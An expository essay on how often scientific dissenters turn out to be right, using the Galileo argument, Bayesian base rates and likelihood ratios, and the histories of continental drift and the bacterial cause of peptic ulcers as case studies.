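# How often dissenters from scientific consensus prove right

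## What consensus, dissent and vindication mean

Scientific dissent is the rejection of a claim that nearly all specialists regard as established. Some dissenters turn out to be right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and geologists came to accept the idea in the 1960s. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced stomach ulcers to a bacterium in the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stress and diet. Far more dissenters turn out to be wrong, and hardly anyone remembers them. How many more, and whether anyone could have told the two groups apart at the time, are questions about frequencies, but people who argue about them mostly cite individual cases.

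### The argument from Galileo

People whose theories scientists have rejected often reply, "They laughed at Galileo too." The Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 for holding that the Earth goes round the Sun, and he was right. People who give this reply are suggesting that their own unpopular theories will probably prove right as well.

That many vindicated thinkers were first ridiculed does not show that ridiculed thinkers are often right. Suppose that in some century ten dissenters were right and colleagues laughed at nine of them, but also at 9,991 people who were wrong. Then 90 per cent of the vindicated had faced ridicule, but only 9 of the 10,000 people ridiculed were right.

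In his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, the astronomer Carl Sagan gave the standard answer to proponents of "borderline beliefs" who respond to criticism by pointing to ridiculed geniuses of the past. People laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, he wrote, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* reproduces this wording, and Quotewise includes the preceding sentence, in which Sagan describes these proponents.

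Sagan's answer does not refute every appeal to Galileo, though. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro's *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"* (2015) describes the linguist Marianne Doury's study of about thirty French television debates from 1988 to 1993 on astrology, homeopathy and similar subjects. Believers compared themselves to Galileo and their critics to the Inquisition, sometimes to get their claim accepted and sometimes only to get the critics to suspend judgment until more research was done. Finocchiaro finds it problematic to call the whole pattern a fallacy. He treats it as an argument from analogy, and the proper reply to an analogy is to show where the two cases differ. One difference is that the Church, not his fellow scientists, persecuted Galileo, as the surgeon David Gorski notes in Respectful Insolence's *The Galileo Gambit* (2005).

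Finocchiaro seems right about the more modest of the two aims. Judging a claim worth testing (pursuit) doesn't require believing it (acceptance), and a claim can deserve a test even when it is very probably false. Jacques Benveniste, a French immunologist who came to see himself as a new Galileo, had his claim tested but not accepted. In 1988 he and twelve co-authors reported in *Nature* that a substance which triggers an allergic reaction in human blood cells still did so after 60 and even 120 successive tenfold dilutions. A sample that starts with about 10²⁴ molecules has roughly one left after 24 dilutions, so the later solutions were almost certainly pure water. Benveniste's team suggested that water keeps a memory of what it once held. The journal's editor, John Maddox, printed the paper on the understanding that investigators would then visit the laboratory. In July they watched the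 team reproduce its result, but the effect disappeared when they hid from the experimenters which tubes held which dilution.

Maddox could not have done that for everyone. Gorski quotes the science writer Michael Shermer as saying that scientists cannot test every fantastic claim, so even someone arguing only that a claim should be investigated needs some estimate of how likely it is to be true.

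### Consensus

A scientific consensus is agreement, among nearly all researchers competent on a question, that a claim is established. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker wanted a stricter rule, under which a consensus exists only when no expert dissents. Boaz Miller objects in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS even though a few scientists deny it, because the consensus view is well institutionalised and theirs is marginal. Tucker's rule would also leave this report with no cases to count, since the first expert to dissent from a consensus would end it.

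A consensus requires the agreement of nearly all specialists, not just a majority. If 70 per cent favour a theory, the question is still in dispute, and the other 30 per cent will not have overturned a consensus if their view prevails.

The word "established" separates consensus from two other kinds of agreement. One is the widely believed conjecture, which experts expect to be true but know they have not shown. In 1980 nearly every number theorist believed Fermat's Last Theorem, but none would have called it proved. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The other is the untested assumption, which nobody has thought to check. Until 1956 physicists assumed that the laws of nature treat left and right alike. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang then noticed that no experiment had tested this for the weak nuclear force, and Chien-Shiung Wu soon showed that the weak force treats left and right differently.

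The boundary is less clear than these cases suggest. Miller cites John Beatty's argument that researchers can agree on a theory without anyone having tested it rigorously, because they largely trust one another's results. Still, guesses and unexamined assumptions presumably fail more often than claims that have survived attempts to refute them, so counting them all as consensus would exaggerate how often dissenters from consensus prove right.

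Researchers have several ways to find out whether a consensus exists, all of them imperfect. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, read abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that were sceptical. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used an algorithm to look for clusters in citation networks, assuming that a citation more often signals agreement than disagreement. Critics found that the clusters change when one separates friendly citations from hostile ones. Researchers can also ask scientists directly. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, describe a survey sent to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Its one question was how far they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 answered, about a third. The sample ran from physics to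 the health sciences, so it measured the opinion of scientists in general rather than that of the competent specialists. Peter Vickers has elsewhere proposed 95 per cent agreement among the relevant scientists as part of a test for claims that will last. An older worry about surveys, which Miller takes from the sociologist Steve Fuller, is that people who tick the same box may have understood the question differently.

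Scientists sometimes publicly agree on a position while disagreeing in private. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* recounts the case of a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists signed a consensus statement that hid major disagreements among them about safe doses, because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. A scientist who contradicted the report in public would have looked like a lone dissenter, even though many others privately disagreed with it too.

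Miller argues that a genuine consensus probably deserves belief when its members share standards of evidence, when several independent kinds of evidence agree, and when the people who hold it are socially varied enough that no common interest or bias explains their agreement. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, backed by many kinds of study, all funded by tobacco companies. It would meet the definition of consensus but still have a good chance of being false.

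### Dissent, denial and rival claims

Dissent is a stated and argued rejection of a consensus claim. This excludes mere dislike of a finding and organised denial, in which a company or a political movement spreads doubt for commercial or political ends. Miller reports that Oreskes and Erik Conway traced claims sceptical of climate change to politically motivated outsiders who knowingly manufactured a controversy. No evidence, however strong, will satisfy people who run such campaigns, because they can always demand more scrutiny.

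Genuine dissent and manufactured doubt are hard to tell apart because motives are hard to see, and a scientist on a company's payroll may believe what he says. Academic standing does not settle the question either. Matthew Nolan observes in Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point* that several prominent deniers of the link between HIV and AIDS have extensive credentials. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner have proposed a test with four conditions, including that wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences and that the dissenting research breaks established standards. But they designed it to identify harmful dissent, so it is of limited use for counting who was right. Tucker and Miller's approach suits that purpose better. They ask what best explains the dissent, and set it aside if the answer is money or ideology. However, manufactured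 doubt presumably consists mostly of false claims, so excluding it raises the success rate of the remaining dissent. Anyone who reports a rate should therefore say whether it includes such campaigns.

Some dissenters only deny the consensus claim, while others also propose an alternative, as Marshall and Warren did when they named a bacterium as a cause of peptic ulcers.

A rival claim can be true only if the bare denial of the consensus claim is also true, so it can never be more probable than the bare denial. If the consensus claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the bare denial has a 5 per cent chance. A rival claim usually has competitors, and five that exclude one another must share that 5 per cent, which gives them at most 1 per cent each on average. The rate at which settled claims are overturned is therefore an upper limit on the success rate of rival claims, as long as dissenters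 choose their targets no better than chance. Dissenters who are good at finding a field's weak spots can exceed that limit.

### Vindication

A dissenting claim is vindicated when specialists in the field later accept its core because of evidence. Whether a dissenter counts as vindicated can therefore depend on which part of the claim is treated as the core. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about the forces that move them. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths from childbed fever in Vienna in the 1840s by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. He blamed decaying matter from corpses, while later doctors blamed bacteria. Most people would call both men vindicated, which seems fair because their colleagues mainly resisted the claim that continents move and the practice of hand-washing.

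Other cases are less clear-cut. Columbus comes first in Sagan's list, but his critics were right on the point in dispute. He believed that Asia lay a few thousand kilometres west of Spain, and the real distance is several times that. Nolan writes that the nutritionist John Yudkin, who argued in 1972 that sugar and not fat was the main cause of rising obesity, "was right". Nutritionists do now take sugar far more seriously than they did, but official advice still limits saturated fat as well. Whether Yudkin was right therefore depends on whether his main claim was that sugar was harmful or that fat was not.

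A consensus can also turn out false in a way that does little to vindicate its opponents. Newton's dynamics is, strictly speaking, false, and Einstein's general relativity has replaced it. But Miller points out that the two theories give the same descriptions of systems at low velocities, and that engineers still use Newton's equations for bridges and satellites. Someone who said in 1800 that Newton was wrong would have been technically correct, but by luck, like a man who reads the right time off a broken watch (Miller's example of a true belief that falls short of knowledge).

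Counting dissenters as vindicated when specialists later agree with them is circular, because it uses a later consensus to judge an earlier one. Dissenters who were right but never recognised are counted as wrong. So are those who are right but not yet recognised, which makes recent dissent look worse than old dissent. Dissenters can also be wrongly counted as right if specialists adopt a false claim.

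Gorski is confident that "eventually in science the truth wins out", even if it takes decades. He may be right, but the historical record cannot confirm it, because any truth that lost for good would be recorded as an error. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose work Miller reviews, gives some reason to think this happens. She argues that consensus often forms through an accidental build-up of interests and influences while rival theories don't get the attention they deserve. The problem is mildest where people can check a claim's consequences without asking the specialists, as they can check whether a ship sailing west reaches Asia. For claims about the distant past or about things nobody can observe, there may be no such check, in which case counts of vindicated dissent include only the dissent that specialists later recognised as right.

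### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group, the reference class, that have a given outcome. Here the outcome is vindication. Choosing the reference class is much of the difficulty. Benveniste directed a laboratory at a French national research institute, four other laboratories in three countries had reproduced his results, and *Nature* published them. Among claims with that kind of support, the base rate might be reasonably high. His claim also contradicted the molecular theory of matter, and the base rate for such claims is close to zero.

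The figures in circulation are rhetorical. Miller writes of "hundreds of misguided contrarians" for every Galileo, and Shermer, in the passage Gorski quotes, writes of "a thousand (or ten thousand) unknowns". Neither had counted, but their figures suggest the range of informed guesses, which spans a factor of ten or more.

A sign is a feature, observable before anyone knows the outcome, that people say is commoner in vindicated than in failed dissent. Its strength is its likelihood ratio: how many times more often it occurs in vindicated dissent than in failed dissent. Bayes' rule combines this with the base rate, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

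odds of vindication given the sign = odds of vindication before × likelihood ratio

If 1 in 1,000 dissenting claims is right, and a sign is 20 times more common among right claims than wrong ones, a claim with that sign has about a 2 per cent chance of being right. The odds before considering the sign are 1 to 999, and multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20/1,019. For example, out of 100,000 dissenting claims, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. If the sign appears in 80 per cent of the right claims and 4 per cent of the wrong ones, 80 right claims and 3,996 wrong ones have it, so someone who backs every claim with the sign will be wrong about 98 times in 100. The sign is strong by most standards and raises the probability nearly twentyfold, but the result is still low because the base rate is very low.

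The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Base rate | No sign considered | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% |

Nobody who cites Galileo has measured the likelihood ratio of ridicule. If colleagues laugh at nine in ten of the dissenters who are right and nine in ten of those who are wrong, the ratio is 1 and ridicule is not evidence either way. If they laugh more readily at bad ideas than at good ones, which would not be surprising, the ratio is below 1 and ridicule is evidence against the dissenter who cites it as support.

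Two signs with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would together supply a ratio of 400, which a single sign may not reach. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent both among the dissenters who were vindicated and among those who failed. Signs of good dissent tend to occur together. For example, a researcher with a post in the field is also more likely to have a laboratory, collaborators and a paper in a good journal. Multiplying a ratio for each of those four signs would count much the same fact four times.

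## Continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers

Defenders of unpopular theories probably cite Wegener and Marshall more than any other modern scientists. Specialists doubted both men's theories at first, but accepted Wegener's after about 55 years and Marshall's after about 11. Whether the initial doubt was a mistake depends on the evidence each man could present at the time.

### Wegener's evidence

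Alfred Wegener was a German meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy. In January 1912 he told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He expanded the lecture into a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, in 1915, and revised it three times before he died on the Greenland ice in 1930.

Geologists already knew that continents now far apart share fossils of land and freshwater life. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that lived in inland waters about 280 million years ago, are found only in southern Africa and eastern South America. Those of the seed fern *Glossopteris* are found in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica. Most European geologists believed that land bridges had once joined these continents and later sunk into the sea.

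Wegener replied that a land bridge on that scale could not sink to the ocean floor, because gravity measurements suggested that continents consist of light rock floating on denser rock, much as icebergs float in water. Geologists call this balance isostasy. If the animals had crossed on dry land and no bridge had sunk, the continents must have moved.

Wegener also found matches in the rocks. A belt of folded mountains crosses the southern end of Africa and stops at the Atlantic, and a similar belt of similar age begins on the other side, south of Buenos Aires. He compared the exercise to fitting the edges of a torn newspaper together and then checking whether the lines of print run across the tear. Two coastlines might fit by accident, but it would be odd if their rocks matched by accident as well.

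Wegener's best evidence was perhaps from climate. Around 300 million years ago, ice sheets left scratched rock and debris in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, while swamp forests that later became coal grew in Europe and North America. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered land on both sides of the equator while much of the north stayed warm. Wegener proposed that the southern continents and India had been joined near the South Pole, where a single polar ice cap could have left all the traces.

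### The case for doubt in the 1920s

Wegener's rival theory was weakest in explaining what force moved the continents. He suggested tidal drag and a slight push towards the equator from the Earth's rotation. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in *The Earth* (1924) that such forces were too weak by a factor of about a million. A tidal force strong enough to shift continents would also have stopped the Earth's rotation within about a year.

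Wegener's theory had another problem, regardless of the size of the force. He explained the Andes by proposing that the continents pushed through the ocean floor and crumpled at the front edge. But an ocean floor soft enough to let a continent through would be too soft to crumple its edge.

Wegener also cited measurements of longitude that expeditions had made in Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. The later figures put Greenland further west, and he mistook errors in the old observations for drift. By the 1929 edition, where he put this evidence ahead of all the rest, he gave rates of up to 36 metres a year and thought that Greenland had parted from Europe within the last 100,000 years. The North Atlantic actually widens by about 2 centimetres a year, and Greenland parted from Europe about 55 million years ago. Greenland's movement was the one claim that others could check directly, and when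 Danish surveyors measured again in the 1930s with better instruments, they found none.

Geologists could also explain the fossils without drift. In the early 1930s, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, two leading American geologists, proposed that narrow strips of land like the Isthmus of Panama had joined the continents. A narrow strip is easier to sink than a continent, so their proposal largely avoided Wegener's objection from isostasy, but it did not explain the ice. Critics of drift also asked why a single landmass would have lasted through most of the Earth's history before breaking up.

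So it was reasonable not to accept drift in the 1920s, but less reasonable to treat the question as closed, because geologists soon answered some of the objections. Critics complained that Wegener had taken his geology from other people's publications. Alexander du Toit, a South African field geologist, went to South America in 1923 to compare its rocks with those he knew at home, and he reported in 1927 that they matched closely in one formation after another. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for the trip, so Americans funded some work on the idea even as most of them rejected it. Arthur Holmes, a British pioneer of dating rocks by their radioactivity, suggested in a 1927 lecture that radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating and that these currents carry the continents along. That is close to the present view, but Holmes had no measurements to support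 it, and he wrote in his 1944 textbook that speculative ideas of this kind "can have no scientific value until they acquire support from independent evidence."

### Why Americans rejected drift more firmly

Geologists in South Africa and parts of Europe were much more willing than Americans to consider drift, although they too knew of no force adequate to move the continents. In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on the theory in New York. Edward Berry, a palaeontologist at Johns Hopkins University, used the occasion to accuse Wegener of picking out the facts that suited him and ending in "a state of auto-intoxication".

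In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Naomi Oreskes, the historian who later surveyed the climate abstracts, tries to explain the difference. She doubts that the lack of a known force to move continents was the main reason. Geologists had accepted the ice ages long before anyone could explain them, and Holmes had proposed a cause of drift by the end of the 1920s but won over few Americans.

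One of her explanations is that Wegener's method looked like advocacy to many American readers. American geologists had learned to consider several hypotheses at once, gather facts, and avoid arguing for any one of them. Wegener stated his conclusion at the start of his book and argued for it to the end.

Another explanation concerns isostasy. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie used a version in which every column of crust has the same mass down to a fixed depth, so high ground must consist of lighter rock. With it they had made accurate corrections to the survey of the whole United States. But in drift theory, mountains formed when the crust was squeezed sideways, which piles up more rock without making it lighter. Many Europeans preferred a version of isostasy in which mountains have deep roots of light rock, which fits squeezing well. American geologists therefore had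 to give up a model that worked in order to accept drift, while Swiss or South African geologists usually did not.

Oreskes's history makes the American rejection of continental drift look less like stubbornness. She attributes it partly to the theory's conflict with a well-tested model and partly to the tone of Wegener's book. Only the first is evidence against the theory, and it counts as evidence even if the model later turns out to be wrong.

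Whether Wegener dissented from a consensus also depends on the country. In the United States nearly all competent geologists agreed that continents stay where they are, so he did. In Europe geologists disagreed about so much (whether the Earth was shrinking, whether continents could sink) that he was closer to being one contender among several.

### The magnetic evidence

The evidence that settled the question came from instruments that did not exist in Wegener's lifetime. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field. At the equator the field is level, and towards the poles it dips more steeply, according to a simple rule:

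tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A lava flow whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees probably cooled at a latitude of about 30 degrees, wherever it lies now. In the 1950s Keith Runcorn, Edward Irving and other physicists and geologists in Britain measured old rocks with new, very sensitive magnetometers. Rocks of different ages in Europe pointed to different positions of the magnetic pole. The pole could have moved while the continents stayed still, but North American rocks gave a separate path for the pole, similar in shape and roughly 30 degrees of longitude away, and the Earth's field has only one north pole at a time. The two paths lined up if the continents were moved together to close the Atlantic.

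Many geologists still held back. Rocks can lose or change their magnetism over hundreds of millions of years, and the measurements scattered widely.

Meanwhile, oceanographers, many of them funded by the US Navy, were mapping the sea floor. In 1962 Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that hot rock rises along the mid-ocean ridges, forms new floor, moves away on both sides, and eventually sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. He called his paper "an essay in geopoetry". In his scheme a continent rides along with the floor next to it and never has to push through anything, so the objection about soft and hard rock no longer applies.

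In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge found a way to test Hess's speculation. (Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, thought of the same test independently, but two journals rejected his paper.) The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and during a reversed period a compass needle would point south. If new sea floor forms at a ridge and moves away, it should record these reversals as magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern on both sides. The widths of the stripes should match the dates of the reversals, which other researchers were working out from lava on land. Those dates put the latest reversal about 700,000 years ago (the present figure is 780,000), so if each side of a ridge moves at 1 centimetre a year, the first boundary should lie about 7 kilometres from the crest on each side.

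In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published the most striking confirmation, a magnetic profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. One half of the profile was almost a mirror image of the other for hundreds of kilometres. In 1967 Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to show that the faults cutting across the ridges slip in the direction that spreading requires, the opposite of what older geology predicted. Drilling in the South Atlantic in 1968 and 1969 showed that the deepest sediment gets steadily older with distance from the ridge.

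Researchers had argued about continental drift for half a century, but most of those working on the subject accepted it within two or three years of the *Eltanin* profile, by about 1968. Some never did, including Jeffreys, who was still arguing against drift when he died in 1989.

### What survived of Wegener's theory

The theory that specialists adopted, plate tectonics, differs a good deal from Wegener's.

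| Wegener's claim | Was he right? |
|---|---|
| The continents once formed one landmass and have moved thousands of kilometres apart | Yes |
| The shared fossils, matching rocks and traces of ice date from that time | Yes |
| No continent-sized land bridge has sunk into the ocean | Yes |
| The continents push through the ocean floor | No: a continent and the floor beside it move together |
| The Earth's rotation and the tides drive the movement | No: heat inside the Earth and the weight of sinking ocean floor drive it |
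| Greenland moves up to 36 metres a year | No: this is more than a thousand times too fast |

Wegener still counts as vindicated because most geologists had rejected the claims he got right, but Jeffreys was also right about the forces. In 1912 Wegener came near the right mechanism when he suggested that the floor of the Atlantic keeps tearing open along its central ridge and that hot rock fills the gap. He left this out of the later editions of his book.

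Very little of the evidence that persuaded geologists in the 1960s came from Wegener. His evidence from fossils and ancient ice sheets had been available for fifty years, and most American geologists had considered it and remained unconvinced. Drift is therefore an awkward example to use in arguing that the experts should have listened in 1926. Ancient climates strongly supported drift, but there were also good objections to the forces proposed to explain it, and geologists could not yet tell which mattered more.

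### A bacterium in the stomach

In the ulcer case, the dissenters produced much of the decisive evidence themselves. Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In the early 1980s many patients still blamed stress, but gastroenterologists mainly blamed acid, and they had evidence. According to the physician Kimball Atwood, writing for Science-Based Medicine, drugs that neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, against about 30 per cent on a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, and nobody could explain why.

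On 12 June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, saw curved bacteria in a sample from an inflamed stomach. According to textbooks, the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Over the next three years he found the same bacteria in many more samples, usually where there was inflammation (gastritis). Others had seen them before. The history in Mobley, Mendz and Hazell's *Helicobacter pylori* (2001) begins in Turin in 1893, with Giulio Bizzozero's drawings of spiral bacteria in the stomachs of dogs. In 1940 two American doctors reported them in about 40 per cent of stomachs that surgeons had removed. Then in the early 1950s another American, Palmer, examined more than 1,000 samples and found none. His result is hard to explain, since over half the population must have carried the bacteria, but the subject then lapsed for twenty years.

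Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined Warren in 1981. Their first 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed. The laboratory was discarding its plates after two days, as it would for a throat swab, but the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, grows too slowly for that. At Easter 1982 the staff left a plate in the incubator while they were on holiday, and they found colonies on it when they returned.

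That plate was part of a study of 100 patients whom doctors at the hospital were examining with an endoscope, a flexible tube for looking into the stomach. Marshall and Warren (1984) published the results in *The Lancet* as *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis*. They saw the bacteria in 58 patients and grew them from 11. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 samples with active inflammation and 2 of 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them. So did 18 of the 22 with gastric ulcers, according to *Helicobacter pylori*, though other accounts give 77 per cent, which would be 17.

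These numbers support the link with gastritis much better than the link with ulcers. Four patients had both kinds of ulcer, so 31 patients had an ulcer, and 27 of them (87 per cent) carried the bacteria. But 31 of the 69 patients without an ulcer (45 per cent) carried them too, so more than half of the carriers had no ulcer. The bacteria might have been causing ulcers in some people, or they might have been settling in stomachs that something else had already damaged. Marshall and Warren admitted that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, but said they believed that the bacterium was a cause of gastritis and "probably" of ulcers.

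The Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* quotes a gastroenterologist, Thomas Lamont, on why he doubted that bacteria caused ulcers. In some surveys, more than 80 per cent of people had the infection. Lamont says that if he had found an organism in 84 per cent of his ulcer patients and also in most people without ulcers, he would have gone on to something else. His objection was a good one, because the infection was common in people with and without ulcers, just as ridicule is common among dissenters who prove right and those who prove wrong.

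### What Marshall showed by drinking the bacteria

Microbiologists have a traditional set of tests, Koch's postulates, for showing that a microbe causes a disease. They find it regularly in the diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease by giving the culture to a healthy animal. Marshall and Warren had done the first two, but the bacteria would not grow in guinea pigs, rabbits or mice, and an attempt with piglets also failed. In July 1984 Marshall had an assistant scrape two dishes of the bacteria into beef broth, then drank it himself.

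*Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985) describes the mild 14-day illness that followed in "a volunteer". A sample taken on the tenth day showed gastritis, which had largely cleared by the fourteenth. He then took an antibiotic as a precaution.

Marshall did not get an ulcer, though many accounts say he did. Weintraub (2010) makes the mistake in the headline, *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, writes in an American Medical Association journal that Marshall documented the formation of his stomach ulcers and their cure. He had shown, in one person, that the bacterium can inflame a healthy stomach. At least for gastritis, this answered the suggestion that the bacteria only move in after the damage. It did not show whether they cause ulcers, as the philosopher Paul Thagard notes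 in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997).

### The eradication trials

If the bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from coming back. *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues, 1988) reports the Perth group's test of this between 1985 and 1987, on 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. The group randomly assigned patients to eight weeks of either cimetidine, a standard acid-reducing drug, or bismuth, a metal compound that kills the bacteria. Each patient also got either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Bismuth with tinidazole cleared the infection most often, in 20 of 27 patients.

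Thagard's companion paper, *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), reports that after ten weeks the ulcer had healed in 92 per cent of the patients without detectable bacteria and in 61 per cent of those who still had them. Within a year, ulcers returned in 21 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second.

The difference is large, but the researchers had randomly assigned only the treatments, not who would get rid of the bacteria. Patients whose infection cleared might have differed in other ways, for example by taking their pills more faithfully. Critics also objected in 1991 that bismuth turns the stools black, so patients could guess what they were taking, and that it might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining directly, regardless of its effect on bacteria.

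In 1993 an Austrian group answered the objection about bismuth by testing antibiotics without it, giving patients the acid-reducing drug ranitidine either alone or with two antibiotics. Thagard reports that ulcers recurred in 85 per cent of those on ranitidine alone and 2 per cent of those who also took the antibiotics. By then a team in Houston had followed patients for two years and found relapses in 95 per cent of those whose ulcers had healed on ranitidine alone, with the bacteria still present.

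In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient infected with *H. pylori*, whether the ulcer was a first attack or a recurrence. The NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) describes the bacterium's link with gastritis as well established, but a causal link with ulcers as "more difficult to establish", because no animal model existed and most infected people never get an ulcer. It says the bacterium appeared to play "an important contributory role". Researchers later produced ulcers in Mongolian gerbils by infecting them with the bacterium.

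Marshall and Warren, who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize, were clearly right in what they wrote in 1984. But the acid theory was also partly right. Most duodenal ulcers require both the infection and acid, drugs such as aspirin cause a large minority of gastric ulcers without bacterial infection, and the standard treatment still combines antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug. Marshall would count as wrong if his core claim were taken to be that acid has nothing to do with ulcers.

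### How much did doctors resist?

The popular account, in which an arrogant profession ignored the truth for a decade, has some support. In 1983 the Australian gastroenterologists' society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its meeting but rejected Marshall's. Martin Blaser, an American expert on infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak that year and thought he was a madman. The cancer researcher David Forman called the idea "totally crazy". According to the Lasker Foundation, Marshall was also short of money for a clinical trial because he had no proof that the bacteria did any harm.

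Atwood called this version a myth in a 2004 essay in *Skeptical Inquirer*, "Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?". He argued that researchers took up the hypothesis quickly and that acceptance kept pace with the trials.

The dates mostly support him. A British team grew the bacterium in September 1983, three months after the first letters in *The Lancet*, and groups in several countries confirmed the link with gastritis within about a year. Forman set out to disprove the theory but later published evidence for it, and Blaser became one of the leading researchers on the bacterium. The first eradication trials appeared in 1987 and 1988, and others followed in 1990 and 1992. The trial that excluded bismuth came in 1993, a year before the panel met.

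The trials could hardly have gone much faster, because the early treatments were poor. In one large study, only about a quarter of the treated patients lost the infection, according to *Helicobacter pylori*. A doctor who switched to antibiotics in 1985 because of the Perth data would have been right about the cause but would have failed to cure most of his patients.

In 1983 Marshall was certain that the theory would win universal acceptance at once and that within two years ulcer treatment would consist essentially of antibiotics, as Tanenbaum (2005) reports in *Delayed Gratification*. In *Helicobacter pylori: what does it taste like?*, Marshall says it took five years from his 1985 paper for journals to print the word "cure", and almost a decade for the main American journals to accept the case as proven. He presents these as long delays, but when he wrote the 1985 paper, the first of the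 trials reviewed here had not been published, and the trial without bismuth was still eight years away.

Atwood's reply works less well for ordinary doctors. Tanenbaum cites a study of American practice in 1995, the year after the panel met, which found that doctors treated only 5 per cent of ulcers with antibiotics and about 75 per cent still mainly with acid-reducing drugs. Most European doctors had apparently switched by then, and Australian doctors had started even earlier. Some researchers also still objected. John Graham argued in *The Lancet* in 1995 that the panel should not have recommended eradication before Koch's postulates had been met for ulcers. By that standard, doctors would have had to wait for the gerbil experiments while patients whose ulcers antibiotics could have cured kept relapsing.

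The researchers who tested the claim seem to have changed their minds about as fast as the evidence came in, while many practising doctors, especially in the United States, lagged years behind. Vindication, as defined here, depends on specialists' views, so it came in 1994 or a little earlier.

### John Lykoudis

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, treated ulcers as an infection before Marshall and Warren did. In 1958 he concluded that gastritis and ulcers were inflammations "due to an infectious agent". By trial and error he developed a pill containing three antibacterial drugs and vitamin A, which he patented as Elgaco. By his own later count, 30,000 patients took it, and he said that it harmed none of them and almost always worked.

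Atwood retells his story from a sympathetic chapter by Basil Rigas and Efstathios Papavassiliou. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript in 1966, and the Greek authorities repeatedly refused to approve the pill. In 1967 he wrote to the minister of health proposing a trial in a state hospital, with 50 patients on the usual treatment and 50 on Elgaco. He complained that he could understand a refusal to approve the drug but not a refusal to test it. The authorities refused the trial too. In 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas, and prosecutors indicted him. He died in 1980, two years before researchers in Perth cultured the bacteria.

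Specialists now accept that most ulcers involve an infection, which vindicates the core of Lykoudis's claim. It is harder to say whether he *knew* this or had merely guessed. His notes cover thousands of patients but do not record how each one fared. His biographers believe that the pill worked, partly because former patients swore that it had and partly because present knowledge makes it plausible. But he did not have that knowledge in the 1960s, so it can't count as evidence he had then. The testimony is also weak evidence. If about 30 per cent of ulcers heal on a placebo, some 9,000 of his 30,000 patients would have got better on anything he gave them, and all of them could have testified sincerely. He also recommended Elgaco for colitis, which *H. pylori* does not cause, so his patients' satisfaction was not always reliable evidence.

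Other doctors could not check the infection itself either. Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacteria, and when regulators asked which organism he meant, he discussed known ones without making a case for any. Flexible endoscopes and methods for culturing such hard-to-grow bacteria came into general use only in the 1970s. The neurologist Steven Novella, quoted in Gorski's own article for Science-Based Medicine, says that Lykoudis's behaviour was indistinguishable from a quack's. Atwood compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with an alternative regimen. Gonzalez too relied on testimonials, claimed that his treatment was harmless, found political allies and asked for a trial. In the trial he was granted, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose chemotherapy lived about three times as long as those who chose his regimen.

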